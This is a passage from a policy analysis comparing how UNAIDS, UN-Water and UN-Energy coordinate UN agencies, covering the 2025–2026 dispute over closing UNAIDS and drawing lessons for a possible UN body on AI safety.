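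On 8 October 2025 the board reaffirmed its slower plan but also asked for coherence with UN80. Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push* describes the board's timetable as clashing with that of Guterres, who wanted to wind UNAIDS down in 2026. The board did not intend to take its next big decision until 2027.

### Who can close a joint programme

The Secretary-General can propose closing UNAIDS, but only ECOSOC, which created the programme, can close it. Each participating agency's governing body decides whether that agency stays in the programme.

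The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) sets out the same route. A working group would report to the UNAIDS board, which would send its conclusions to ECOSOC for a decision. The UN would separately invite the four specialised agencies among the 11 cosponsors (WHO, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank) to decide on their own participation. The document names Byanyima and the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, as joint leads for the closure. Six months later, Byanyima welcomed the board's decision to reject it.

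The board has more power in practice than in law. ECOSOC could overrule it, but only if a majority of members were willing to close a programme that the board wanted to keep, despite opposition from many of the governments that care most about HIV.

Others can weaken UNAIDS without a vote in ECOSOC. If the ten main donors stopped paying, the secretariat would have to close regardless of the resolution. If a few large agencies withdrew, UNAIDS would have little left to coordinate. The Secretary-General could also weaken it by leaving the post of Executive Director empty.

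A joint programme for AI would be just as hard for one official to abolish. That would give it some protection if a safety finding annoyed a powerful government, but not if that government was one of its main donors.

### What the working group considered

The board met again in Brasília from 16 to 18 December 2025. Tan (2026), an NGO delegate from Asia and the Pacific, recounts that the talks had begun with saving money but had widened by then to the timetable and reasons for a transition. The board adopted a global AIDS strategy running to 2031, five years after the Secretary-General wanted UNAIDS to close. It also agreed to set up a working group on the programme's future.

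At the same meeting, the board divided the cosponsors into two ranks. UNDP, the UN Population Fund, UNHCR, UNICEF, UNODC and WHO became lead cosponsors. The International Labour Organization, UN Women and the World Food Programme became affiliates, as did UNESCO and the World Bank, two of the six founders. The ranking partly addresses an old complaint that agencies remained cosponsors whether or not they could still contribute, but it also makes education and labour less central to a programme meant to treat HIV as more than a medical problem.

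The working group had 12 members and two co-facilitators, who served unpaid as individual experts and were expected to give it at least a day a week. Agencies could nominate HIV experts, but not people involved in running the joint programme. The bureau asked for a plan "based on a realistic financial scenario" that would show which functions to keep together, which to hand to single agencies and which to move outside the UN. The group also had to propose governance that would preserve the role of communities. This mattered because the NGO seats rest on ECOSOC resolutions about UNAIDS and would have no legal basis if the programme ended.

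By mid-2026 the group had produced an interim report whose options included a smaller secretariat, a hub hosted by another part of the UN, and a merger. According to UNAIDS, the report ruled out closure by the end of 2026. A smaller secretariat would have been the least disruptive choice, since UNAIDS had already made most of the cuts. A merger might have saved more on administration, but the host's governing body could have taken over decisions that governments, agencies and NGOs had discussed together on the UNAIDS board.

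The board discussed the options at its next regular meeting, which UNAIDS (2026) described in a press release on 2 July. The Netherlands, which chaired the board, wanted to fold UNAIDS into the UN system while protecting its work with communities and its basis in human rights. The Philippines, which had close to 50 new HIV infections a day, supported reforms that reduced duplication but wanted to keep what was distinctive about the programme.

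UNAIDS's finances had steadied by then, at a much lower level. Its managers told an independent oversight committee, which did not exist when the inspectors visited in 2019, that planned spending for 2026 now matched expected income. They also wanted the committee's help explaining UNAIDS's finances to the board and the working group, according to minutes from UNAIDS (2026). Some countries with UNAIDS offices had begun to help pay for them. This gives those countries more say in whether an office survives, though the countries that can pay are not always the ones that most need an office.

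### The board chooses a hub

The working group's final report recommended keeping UNAIDS as a small, focused "hub". At a special session in Geneva on 26 October 2026, the board unanimously agreed to continue the programme and endorsed the report's direction, according to *Kenya* (2026), an article from the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM carried by allAfrica.

| | Board's plan, June 2025 | Secretary-General's proposal, September 2025 | Board's decision, October 2026 |
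|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Less than half its former size, with closure possible by about 2030 | Closes by the end of 2026 | Continues as a small hub with four functions |
| Technical work on HIV | Fewer cosponsors take the lead | Other UN bodies absorb it in 2027 | The cosponsors lead it, each in its own field |
| Next step | Review by June 2027 | Plan for closure, then a decision by ECOSOC | Costed plan for the board; decision reported to ECOSOC |

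The hub keeps the four functions from the 2025 plan. The main change is that the cosponsors are to carry out most of the programme's technical work. Cullinan (2026), in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*, reports that the working group chose the cosponsors for their expertise and their presence in more than 130 countries. UNAIDS would keep staff in every region to help countries monitor their epidemics, among other tasks. National institutions would gradually take over its work within individual countries.

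Much of the shrinking had already happened. The secretariat had gone from 608 staff to 294. Only 19 of those remaining worked in Geneva, and about two thirds worked in sub-Saharan Africa. Its 2026 budget was $85.1 million, with 55% for staff and 39% for activities. That was almost 40% below its average core allocation of $140 million a year in 2018–2019, before adjusting for inflation.

With these numbers, the secretariat moves back towards the size its founders planned in 1995. If the cosponsors leave gaps in the work, the secretariat will come under pressure to fill them, as it did when it was larger, but it will have far less money.

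A transition team of secretariat staff, cosponsors and two community representatives must now prepare a fully costed plan. The changes will come in phases that depend on how ready each country is. The team will start under uncertain leadership, because Byanyima's term ends in December 2026 and the Secretary-General, whose own term ends that month, will have to name an interim replacement.

Under the UN80 timetable, ECOSOC was due to decide in November 2026. The board asked its chair, the Dutch ambassador Erica Schouten, to report its conclusions to ECOSOC, but neither ECOSOC nor UNAIDS seems to have announced a decision by early December. Southern African health ministers evidently did not think the board's vote had settled the matter. On 13 November UNAIDS (2026) publicised their warning that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS as a public health threat by 2030.

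### The arguments for and against closure

The Secretary-General's office argued that closure would protect the UN's work on HIV. Mohammed told the October session that he had wanted to "preserve and strengthen the UN's HIV response in face of disruption" and to base it more firmly in countries. On this view, the expertise matters more than the organisation that holds it. WHO, UNICEF and UNDP will still have offices in poor countries after UNAIDS closes, and it may be wasteful to pay for a separate centre while the agencies beneath it are cutting staff.

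Progress against the epidemic gives this argument some support. Byanyima (2025) told ECOSOC in July that new infections had fallen to 1.3 million in 2024 and AIDS deaths to 630,000, 61% and 70% below their peaks. A special programme made sense when HIV was a new and untreatable disease that several agencies were fighting over. It is fair to ask whether HIV still needs one now that there are effective drugs.

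The savings are more doubtful. Cullinan notes that closure was part of a plan to cut costs when the UN was desperately short of money. But UNAIDS is funded by voluntary contributions, so closing it would do little for the UN's regular budget. The direct saving would go to the donors, and nothing in the proposal could commit them to spending it on the agencies' HIV work.

Opponents first objected to the timing. Achrekar said closing UNAIDS abruptly would be "a nail in the coffin of the HIV response". In 2025 the secretariat had been helping countries cope with the sudden loss of donor money and tracking how it affected the people most at risk. If the secretariat had closed during that work, governments might have lost both the help and much of the evidence about the cuts' effects.

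The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation made a broader case in *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset*, writing that preserving UNAIDS "is not about protecting an institution" and that the crisis called for strong leadership and coordination. The delegates had reason to worry about what would replace it. A health ministry may be willing to work with WHO on HIV medicines but much less willing to discuss sex work or drug use with the people concerned. Byanyima had told ECOSOC that more countries were criminalising the groups most at risk. No cosponsor's governing body gives those groups a place comparable to the NGO seats at UNAIDS.

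There was also a procedural objection. The board had spent 18 months preparing its plan and had sent it to ECOSOC before the Secretary-General published a different one that did not mention it. Even a government that favoured closure could object to that, because it made the board's decisions look provisional to the donors whose money UNAIDS was trying to keep.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had something to gain or lose. The secretariat's leaders were defending their organisation, and the NGO delegates would have lost their seats. Cosponsors might have picked up some of the secretariat's work and money. The Secretary-General needed visible savings before he left office. The board's unanimous vote is better evidence that governments saw some value in UNAIDS than anything these parties said, since both donors and recipients sit on the board. But it is limited evidence of support, because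 a government can vote to keep a programme without having to pay for it.

By October 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Both wanted a smaller centre, with the agencies doing the technical work. They still differed on whether HIV needed its own secretariat and board, and on how soon to change. The hub plan keeps the secretariat and the board, and takes more time.

Both plans also rely on the agencies doing more, but most of them cut their HIV staff when their core funding fell, and they face their own cuts under UN80. If WHO or UNODC cannot afford an HIV specialist in a country where it now leads, the hub, with $85 million a year, will have little money to send one.

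## UN-Water: a coordination body with a small secretariat

UN-Water is the forum where UN agencies coordinate their work on fresh water and sanitation. Its secretariat had six or seven staff in 2018. The consultants who reviewed UN-Water in 2009 and 2018 found that it helped the agencies take common positions in global negotiations but had little effect on their work in individual countries.

Water resembles AI in that many UN agencies deal with it and none is in charge. UNICEF and WHO work on drinking water and toilets, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on irrigation, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) on rainfall and floods, and the IAEA on tracing groundwater with isotopes. Their attempts to coordinate date from a UN conference at Mar del Plata, Argentina, in 1977. According to Keen and Ratynska's *External Review of UN-Water* (2009), the committee that followed held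 meetings and issued documents, but a review in the late 1990s found that it offered little leadership and left gaps and overlaps in place. In 2003 the agency heads, who sit on the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, set up UN-Water through the board. They needed no treaty or vote by governments, so they could do the same for AI.

### Who belongs, who decides and who pays

UN-Water had 26 members in 2009 and 35 by 2024, all of them UN entities. Each member sends a senior programme manager, and these managers make the main decisions in closed sessions, according to a second *External Review of UN-Water* (Swann and André, 2018). Outside bodies, such as professional associations and charities, can join as partners but attend only the open sessions. Governments have no seats, although interested ones may sit in. At UNAIDS, by contrast, only governments vote.

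The Secretary-General customarily appoints the head of a UN agency to chair UN-Water for two years. The programme managers elect a vice-chair from among themselves, and a senior official from the UN's economic and social department in New York acts as secretary. A small technical unit, mostly in Geneva, does the daily work. Agencies work together in task forces and expert groups. A steering group made up of the chair, vice-chair, secretary and four programme managers approves the plans and budgets for these groups.

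UN-Water cannot tell a member what to do, and it does not carry out water projects. It can point out that two agencies are doing the same work in the same place, but only the agencies can decide which should stop. It has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) holds its trust fund and recruits its staff.

UN-Water budgeted about $3.7 million for its core work in 2016 and 2017, half of it for salaries, but seems to have received less than 60% of that budget. The UNAIDS secretariat's core allocation for 2018 and 2019 was $280 million. Sweden supplied 63% of UN-Water's core funding, Switzerland 32% and the Netherlands 4%, so UN-Water depended even more on a few donors than UNAIDS did.

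The agencies contribute mostly staff time. A 2015 survey of almost half the members put their average in-kind contribution at $1.9 million, of which 63% was staff time and 17% was travel. The central budget therefore greatly understates what coordination costs. WMO also lends office space and pays a symbolic $10,000 a year as a trial of a membership fee. Swann and André doubted that such fees could cover the technical unit's salaries, because some agencies already struggled to justify sending people to the meetings.

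### What the 2009 review asked for

To review UN-Water, Mark Keen and Aneta Ratynska, consultants at a British firm, interviewed 45 members, partners, donors and staff and sent out 75 questionnaires, of which 21 were returned. UN-Water had no baseline figures or targets, so they judged its impact mainly by what people told them, which they checked against documents. They wanted the report to reflect consensus, and most of their recommendations were ones their interviewees already agreed on. The review is therefore better evidence of what the agencies would accept than of what would have worked best.

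Everyone Keen and Ratynska consulted thought UN-Water was needed, but many wanted more from it. The reviewers concluded that it had to "deliver more impact" for people to keep seeing it as relevant. Donors were the most critical, and all those the reviewers spoke to had expected UN-Water to have much more influence on the agencies' work in individual countries.

The reviewers also found that too much depended on a few able people. One interviewee compared leading UN-Water to "herding cats". The chief technical adviser worked from the chair's agency, then FAO in Rome, and might have changed whenever the chair did. The reviewers recommended a permanent core team of four to six staff to support the chair without rotating with the post. They also wanted a neutral agency, such as UNOPS, to manage the trust fund permanently. Britain had paid into the fund since 2007, and Norway and Sweden since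 2008. The money had already paid for two advisers, one for the chair and one for the secretary.

UN-Water had little control over the agency staff who did its work, since they reported to their own agencies. In the recommendations on task forces, the reviewers noted that hiring consultants was often the best way to get something done, because UN-Water could hold a consultant to an agreement. An AI forum could have the same trouble if it asked an ITU engineer to finish a testing standard while the engineer's manager at ITU wanted something else.

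Some donors and partners thought a new water agency might have more power to act. UN-Water's member organisations said a new agency was unnecessary and would halt progress. Keen and Ratynska agreed with the members and interpreted the donors' view as a wish for UN-Water to fulfil more of its mandate. They may have been right, but the members had an obvious reason to oppose an agency that could have taken over some of their work.

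### What the 2018 review found

Peregrine Swann and Nathalie André heard from 49 people, 45 in interviews or written answers and four through an online survey. They had invited 30 more contacts to complete the survey and sent three requests. Their summary mentions feedback from "over 49 Members and Partners", but only about two thirds of the 49 belonged to either group. The rest included donors, former chairs and UN-Water's own staff. Nearly all were insiders, and none represented a government that receives the agencies' help with water. Their praise is therefore somewhat less reliable, though they were also well placed to know UN-Water's faults.

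Respondents who scored UN-Water's coordination out of five gave it an average of 3.2 at global level, 2.0 in regions and 1.6 in countries. The regional and country averages are each based on fewer than 20 people. Several respondents said that coordination in countries was not UN-Water's job, although its terms of reference include it. UN-Water had tried to run a regional arrangement in Africa, but closed it after an external review in 2015.

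The reviewers mainly praised UN-Water for becoming "one voice" for the UN on water. Respondents gave it much of the credit for Goal 6, the water and sanitation goal among the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in 2015. UN-Water had prepared technical advice that the agencies could support together, which gave diplomats one text to work from. Other things also influenced the negotiations, and the reviewers found it difficult to say how much of water's new prominence was due to UN-Water. UN-Water also had a weaker voice on other subjects. Respondents rated its technical input to the development goals at nearly four out of five, but its input to the Paris climate agreement at less than two.

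Having an agency head as chair, a change since 2009, drew the most enthusiasm, and the reviewers called it a "game changer". An agency head sits on the Chief Executives Board and can raise water issues directly with the heads of other agencies. But an agency head has little time for UN-Water and leaves the post after two years. Much of the work falls to the vice-chair, who has a job at another agency and has to put that agency's interests aside.

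UN-Water could not correct its most serious fault by itself. One interviewee said that all the agencies wanted the others coordinated, but "none of them wish to be coordinated themselves". Swann and André saw no quick solution while the agencies answered to separate governing boards. Programme managers also missed deadlines or came to meetings unprepared. Some told UN-Water's staff "you need to do this" when the work was partly their own.

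Other faults were easier to correct. Partners resented being excluded from the closed sessions, and members found the financial reports unclear. The mandate dated from 2003 and still referred to expired development goals. Drinking water and sanitation got more attention than rivers, lakes and groundwater. The reviewers also recommended a regularly updated map of what each agency was doing, which suggests that after 15 years UN-Water still lacked a reliable way to spot duplication.

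By then UN-Water had followed most of the advice of 2009, apart from the part that donors had cared about most.

| Advice in 2009 | Position in 2018 |
|---|---|
| A permanent core team of four to six staff | Done; six or seven staff, one of them in New York |
| A neutral agency to hold the trust fund | Done; UNOPS |
| Track spending against results | Indicators and budgets in place, but members still wanted clearer accounts |
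| Streamline the programmes under UN-Water's name | Done; UN-Water had closed two, on training and on publicity |
| Clear terms and limits for task forces | Done, though some managers thought stronger agencies drove the choice of subjects |
| A way to cooperate inside countries | Not done; UN-Water planned a task force for 2018 |

UN-Water could carry out the first five with money from a few donors and its members' consent. The last would have required agencies to change their plans in dozens of countries, and UN-Water could not make them do so, even with a larger office or a better-known chair.

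Swann and André also asked whether UN-Water should become a stronger body. They found "little enthusiasm" for following UNAIDS or turning into an organisation, although respondents acknowledged that UNAIDS had raised a lot of money and affected the epidemic. Several thought UN Women, a full UN entity since 2011, might be a better model. Others liked a plan, supported by six European governments, for an intergovernmental body on water. The reviewers advised UN-Water to discuss with governments both that plan and the appointment of a special representative for water, who would have more time than the chair.

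### What the agencies share and what they keep

The agencies have found it easier to combine information than operations. To monitor Goal 6, WHO, UNICEF and other agencies each collect data on their own part of the subject, and UN-Water brings the results together on one website. No agency had to hand over its data programme to another. Respondents in 2018 gave this monitoring and reporting 3.9 out of five, their highest score.

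The UN World Water Development Report requires closer cooperation. UNESCO publishes it for UN-Water, and UNESCO's World Water Assessment Programme, an office near Perugia in Italy, coordinates the work. UNESCO's oversight division commissioned *Evaluation of the World Water Assessment Programme* (Dani, Delcaux and Pasquier, 2024) to examine how this work had gone since 2015. The evaluation draws on interviews with 36 people, surveys of officials and academics, and a visit to the office. The programme had asked for the evaluation, and both the programme and its main funder, the Italian government, had people on the group that commented on the draft.

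UN-Water's members and partners together choose a theme for each report, such as groundwater. In September the contributors hold a workshop to agree on an outline and divide up the chapters. One agency then leads on each chapter, using its own staff or outside experts. An editor at the Perugia office makes the chapters consistent, and the report comes out on World Water Day, 22 March. Until 2014 the report ran to more than 400 pages and appeared every three years. It is now annual and much shorter, but each edition takes two years to write and another to publicise, so the office works on three editions at once.

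The agencies contribute their knowledge, their staff's time and, to some extent, their names. Ten of them led chapters more than five times in nine years. But neither UN-Water nor the other agencies finance the report, and UNESCO gives the programme nothing from its regular budget. Nearly all the core funding comes from Italy, which promised €1.6 million a year in 2013 and cut this to about €1.2 million in 2017, when it reduced its overall state budget.

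The office had 28 staff in 2009, 19 in 2015 and about ten by 2024. It still produced the report on time and to a good standard, but the evaluators warned that one illness just before publication could delay an edition. Structural problems had closed about three quarters of its building since 2019. The evaluators recommended moving, but only to another Italian city, because of the donor's wishes. A single government that funded an AI assessment office on these terms could decide where the experts worked and how many there were without changing their report.

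Agencies also keep control of their own chapters. The evaluators found that lead agencies wrote them "in silo", which made it harder to treat the subject as a whole. Authors missed deadlines or submitted substandard work, which the Perugia office had to fix without having any authority over the authors.

Credit has caused the most resentment, which matters because an agency that gets little credit can assign its experts to other work. Some contributors complained that readers saw the report as UNESCO's, and that the Perugia office had changed titles without the others' formal consent. In 2020 UN-Water issued written rules on roles and branding, which reduced the tension but did not end it. The office's staff felt that the other agencies undervalued their work. One interviewee said the programme has two masters, UNESCO and UN-Water.

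UNESCO may also compete with the report it publishes. In 2023 its hydrology programme announced a separate scientific assessment of the world's water every five or six years, similar to the climate panel's reports. UNESCO officials said the two would serve different readers, but staff in Perugia feared losing attention and donors. Overlap can therefore arise within a lead agency as well as between agencies.

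In 2023, 1,227 academic articles cited the water report, up from 229 in 2015. Whether governments act on it is less clear. Of the 128 citations that the evaluators found in policy documents, 62 came from the UN itself and only six from national governments. Their database was incomplete, especially for Africa, so the true number is probably higher. In their survey, 42% of policymakers said they had used the report to help write a policy or programme, but UNESCO had supplied the mailing lists and only about a third of those contacted replied.

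### What has changed since 2018

The UN has added to these arrangements without giving UN-Water power over its members. In 2023 the General Assembly asked for a UN-wide strategy on water and sanitation, and UN-Water coordinated the drafting. The strategy came out in July 2024 and sets common aims. Two months later Guterres appointed Retno Marsudi, a former foreign minister of Indonesia, as his first special envoy on water. Her post resembles the special representative role that Swann and André had suggested, and it gives water a senior advocate who does not also run an agency.

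Governments are also becoming involved more regularly. The conference due to open in Abu Dhabi in the second week of December 2026 is only the third UN water conference in nearly 50 years (El Safty and Jessop, 2026, *UN water talks seek momentum after climate summit divisions*). There should now be one every three years, under a resolution from the United Arab Emirates and Senegal that other countries backed in November (Massoud and Al Mahmoud, 2026, *UN water summit to be held every three years*). The Emirati ambassador to the UN wants countries to arrive ready to make commitments and leave ready to act on them (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Water Conference*). Regular conferences would give governments a place to discuss water together, which is part of what the proposed intergovernmental body was meant to provide, but they would not give UN-Water a governing board.

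El Safty and Jessop describe international cooperation on water as still fragmented. Their description applies mostly to governments, which disagree about shared rivers and money for reasons that no forum of agencies could remove. The United States has announced its withdrawal from UN-Water, although states are not members.

The UN80 savings are likely to affect UN-Water mainly through its members. UN-Water's own office is so small that cutting it would save the UN little, but its member agencies supply most of the labour. An agency that has to cut its water staff can send fewer people to meetings and write fewer chapters, and UN-Water has no budget to replace those staff.

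## UN-Energy: coordination where no UN agency is in charge

UN-Energy is a forum for the UN agencies that work on energy. It has no dedicated fund, and its members are still asking for the clear roles and measurable goals that a 2010 review called for. No independent evaluator seems to have examined it, so the evidence comes mostly from its own papers and one academic comparison.

Energy is the closest of the three cases to AI safety. WHO had led the UN's work on AIDS before UNAIDS existed, and the water agencies had coordinated in some form since the 1970s, but nobody at the UN was responsible for energy as a whole. The one UN agency devoted to energy, the IAEA, deals with nuclear power. Schubert and Gupta (2013), in *Comparing Global Coordination Mechanisms on Energy, Environment, and Water*, attribute this gap partly to governments, most of which did not want an international agency to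 control something their security depended on. Governments may be just as protective of frontier AI. As with AI, much of the expertise on energy also lies outside the UN, in companies and in the International Energy Agency, which works under the OECD.

### How the agencies set it up

In 2002 governments meeting in Johannesburg agreed on a plan for sustainable development, and UN agencies had to decide how they would help carry out its sections on energy. At a July 2003 meeting of the UN's Environment Management Group, which coordinates the agencies' environmental work, a representative of the World Meteorological Organization pointed out that the UN had no system-wide arrangement for coordinating work on energy.

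The programme committee of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination took up the question that September. Its *Report of the High-Level Committee on Programmes at its sixth session* (2003) lists the ways UN agencies already worked together, including a single lead agency, temporary teams and a joint programme like UNAIDS, so the officials knew about the UNAIDS model. But the agency heads had recently closed their standing committees and wanted something more flexible than "formalistic and bureaucratic machinery". For energy, the committee asked the agencies most concerned to write their own proposal.

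Energy experts from the agencies met in Rome for two days in April 2004, drafted terms of reference and elected a chair. The committee approved a revised version within seven weeks, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-Level Committee on Programmes at its intersessional meeting* (2004). UN-Energy first met in Paris that July, ten months after the committee took up the question, compared with more than two and a half years for UNAIDS. The agencies could move quickly because none of them had to give up money, staff or authority.

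UN-Energy's structure resembles UN-Water's. Senior managers from its member agencies decide its programme, and the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs provides the secretariat. In 2007 the members formed three groups, on access to energy, energy efficiency and renewable energy. Two or three agencies led each group and largely set its aims.

### The chairman's review of 2010

Kandeh Yumkella, the head of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), had chaired UN-Energy for about two years when he commissioned its strategic review, *Looking to the Future* (2010). Two of his UNIDO staff, Morgan Bazilian and Patrick Nussbaumer, led the review with help from Mark Keen, who had just reviewed UN-Water, and a colleague at Keen's firm. The team read documents, interviewed 20 people, most of them in the UN, and received 13 completed questionnaires.

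The reviewers assumed that an effective UN-Energy would be useful, that it could not continue unchanged, and that governments were unlikely to create a UN energy agency soon. They therefore did not ask whether an agency would have done better, or whether UN-Energy should close. They were frank about its weaknesses, but each weakness also supported the case for the larger budgets they described.

UN-Energy had no full-time staff and no fund. UNIDO paid for most of its modest programme because UNIDO's head chaired UN-Energy. A new chair from a poorer or less interested agency could have left it with almost nothing. Members met by video or alongside other events. They had no common work plan with deadlines, and the roles of the secretariat and the chair's advisers were unclear.

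The mandate was also vague. The terms of reference set out UN-Energy's goals but not how to reach them or how to recognise success. Some members wanted a place to exchange information, while others wanted UN-Energy to influence what the agencies did. The reviewers thought a task assigned from outside, such as monitoring a global energy target for governments, would give it more standing.

Fewer than half of the 21 members took part regularly. Some saw too little benefit, and others were wary of letting anyone coordinate them. According to the reviewers, a forum without authority has to earn its members' trust through early successes, but it needs staff and money to achieve any, and members are slow to provide these until they see results. A UN forum on AI could face the same problem if it asked agencies to lend engineers for a joint test of a model. Each agency might wait for proof that such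 tests were useful, which the forum could not supply without the engineers.

UN-Energy's members had published joint papers, including one in 2005 on energy and poverty that the World Bank and UNDP largely wrote. They had also agreed on a common UN position on biofuels, a difficult subject because fuel crops can compete with food. The reviewers' best example of large-scale joint work was a programme in West Africa with the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries. These achievements were small compared with what the agencies did separately. A companion report described 40 energy programmes among UN-Energy's 22 partners, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *UN-Energy Publishes Strategic Reviews of Progress and Future Work* (2010).

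The review ended with three options and did not recommend any of them.

| | Knowledge network | Advisory coalition | Global energy platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2–3 million a year | $5–7 million a year | $15–20 million |
| Staff | 3–5 | 6–8 | More than 20 |
| Main change | A small permanent secretariat and a fund for joint work | An advisory board of about ten influential people, and monitoring of the agencies' energy work | An assembly of governments and others approves a single work plan in a few areas |
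| Approval needed | The Chief Executives Board's programme committee | The Chief Executives Board or its programme committee | Probably the UN General Assembly or ECOSOC |

The global energy platform would have been close to a joint programme. The agencies would have become "sponsors" and sat on a board, with a chief executive running an independent secretariat. They would also have had to give up some control over their own work in the areas the plan covered. The cosponsors of UNAIDS never gave up that control, even with far more money on offer.

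### Sustainable Energy for All

*The UN and Energy* (Leopoldsson, 2014) found that energy had become more prominent at the UN since the 1970s. In 2011 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon launched Sustainable Energy for All, an initiative to bring modern energy to everyone by 2030 and to speed up the spread of renewables and energy efficiency. Yumkella left UNIDO to lead it. The initiative began inside the UN and later became a separate organisation, SEforALL, with its own governance board.

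The initiative also received most of the money in the UN Energy trust fund, which opened in November 2012. By the end of 2025 the fund had taken in $12.7 million, 89% of it from Britain, Denmark and Sweden, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). The UN bodies that received the money spent it as follows:

| Purpose | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
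| Sustainable Energy for All | $11.54 million | 92% |
| UN-Energy itself | $0.99 million | 8% |
| Total | $12.53 million | 100% |

UN-Energy's share over the fund's whole life was less than half of what the cheapest option in the 2010 review would have cost for one year. Donors interested in energy apparently preferred to pay for a campaign with its own goals rather than for meetings between agencies, although the UN may have set up the fund mainly for the campaign. The fund stopped operating at the end of 2022.

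SEforALL now works on a scale that UN-Energy has never approached. SEforALL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its part in a $500 million renewable energy fund in Nigeria and in securing more than €34 million for an initiative in Sierra Leone. SEforALL also says that projects it financed or managed improved energy services for more than 1,000 health centres. These are its own figures, and others paid for much of the work, but they show what a body can attempt when it has its own staff and can raise money for projects. Like IRENA, the intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, SEforALL takes part in UN-Energy's meetings as a partner, so the separation gave UN-Energy another organisation to coordinate with.

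UN-Energy fared less well after Yumkella. An old, undated page on its website lists the chair as vacant, and the "Activities" section has several lines of placeholder Latin text instead of a description of UN-Energy's work. An unfinished web page proves little about the agencies' work, but it is relevant because sharing information was one of UN-Energy's main purposes.

### The relaunch and what members said about it

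After a UN energy summit in September 2021 gave it a new task, UN-Energy launched a Plan of Action Towards 2025 and a network for governments and others that had made voluntary energy pledges (SDG Knowledge Hub, *UN-Energy Plan of Action Sends SDG 7 Roadmap into Implementation Phase*). The plan's targets included doubling annual global investment in clean energy and helping 500 million people get electricity, according to Global Issues' *New plan to accelerate clean energy access for millions globally* (2022). It also aimed to help a billion people get clean cooking fuels or stoves.

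The largest figures associated with UN-Energy come from the pledges, called Energy Compacts. By September 2025, governments, companies and others had promised $1.6 trillion and mobilised $284 billion, or about 18% of that, according to the United Nations' *Leaders and Experts Join SDG7 Action Forum* (2025). But some of them would probably have invested anyway, so the totals do not show how much UN-Energy added.

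UN-Energy's members reviewed the plan in a 90-minute video meeting on 19 March 2025. Eighteen organisations took part, including the secretariat. According to the minutes (UN-Energy, 2025), members credited the plan with raising energy's political profile and supporting research and negotiations. They also cited the compacts, then worth $1.4 trillion. The minutes give no figure for how many of the 500 million people had gained electricity with UN-Energy's help. Members agreed they needed to document their results, and the secretariat said it would coordinate a progress report.

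Some of the obstacles they described were beyond UN-Energy's control, such as falling aid and the small share of energy finance that reaches the poorest countries. Others were internal to UN-Energy, which was meeting less often and could not expand joint projects because it had no trust fund. Members wanted clearer roles, more meetings in person and a revived fund, and they suggested learning from UN-Water.

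In April the members made more specific requests, asking for indicators of success and a division of labour, according to further minutes from UN-Energy (2025). They also wanted a planned retreat in New York to be open to people online, because several agencies had trouble paying for travel. In June they discussed working on clean cooking, the compacts, minerals, digital technology and data. The case for UN-Energy in particular to take on these subjects had to come across "more strongly", according to the summary from UN-Energy (2025). After 21 years, the members were still working out what the forum could do that the agencies could not do without it.

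Much of this repeats the 2010 review, which had also called for clear roles, a funded work plan and indicators. The members had hoped to have a new plan by September 2025. UN-Energy, which now has more than 30 members and partners, launched a work programme for 2026 to 2030 in July 2026. It covers six broad areas, including foresight, data and partnerships.

### What outsiders have found

UN-Energy does not seem to have had an independent evaluation comparable to those of UNAIDS or UN-Water. The closest was an external review it commissioned from Luis Gomez-Echeverri in 2007. Gomez-Echeverri called UN-Energy a "timely, albeit modest response" to the UN's shortcomings on energy, and advised it to sharpen its vision, improve its governance and choose a clearer focus. The trust fund's rules allowed it to pay for reviews and evaluations as direct costs, but it spent nothing under that heading.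 Because UN-Energy received so little money, donors may have had little reason to ask for an evaluation.

As a result, nobody can say with confidence whether the agencies' energy work would have been less coordinated without UN-Energy. Its record also does not prove that coordination fails, because UN-Energy had too little money and staff to test the idea fairly.

Schubert and Gupta, writing from outside the UN in a peer-reviewed article, compared UN-Water, their main case, with UN-Energy and the Environment Management Group. They chose bodies that dealt with subjects related to water and had operated for some time. They examined each body's mandate, structure and products, using the bodies' own documents, earlier evaluations and confidential interviews that Schubert had conducted for a master's thesis in 2010. Much of their evidence on UN-Energy therefore dates from before Sustainable Energy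 for All.

They gave each body a plus, a minus or a mixed mark on 17 points, ranging from how well it shared knowledge to how much authority it had. Adding up the marks gives these totals:

| | Plus | Mixed | Minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-Energy | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Environment Management Group | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| UN-Water | 4 | 7 | 6 |

UN-Energy got its two pluses for keeping an overview of the agencies' work and for giving countries coherent support. All three bodies got a minus for authority, staff, core funding and resources. The marks are only a rough guide, because they reflect the authors' judgement and the totals give a point about publicity the same weight as one about authority.

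Schubert and Gupta then identified three design features that might help such bodies coordinate:

- A link to an organisation with a clear mandate for the subject. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) hosts the Environment Management Group's secretariat, and its head chairs the group. Energy and water have no equivalent of UNEP. The authors warn that such a link can also let a few organisations set the agenda.
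- Products that feed into official decisions. The Environment Management Group responds to UNEP's policy decisions, whereas the authors compare the papers of UN-Energy and UN-Water to "free-floating advice", which nobody has formally requested or has to use.
- Formal relations with organisations outside the UN. UN-Water gives them partner status. UN-Energy did not at the time, although officials had stressed the need to involve outsiders when they planned it in 2003.

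The paper presents these as hypotheses, and three cases are too few to test them. The first two features both rest on the Environment Management Group's closeness to UNEP, so it is impossible to tell which of them matters. The paper also rates UN-Water higher overall than the Environment Management Group, even though UN-Water has neither feature.

Their main conclusion has more support, because it fits all three bodies and the UN-Water reviews. Coordination bodies are easy to set up because they are small and cheap and threaten nobody's mandate. For the same reasons, they have little power to steer their members. This matters less when the agencies already have compatible aims and only need to keep each other informed. When their aims conflict, someone has to decide which agency will change its plans, and Schubert and Gupta think this often takes authority or money that coordination bodies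 lack. Some of these bodies start projects of their own instead, which makes their purpose even less clear.

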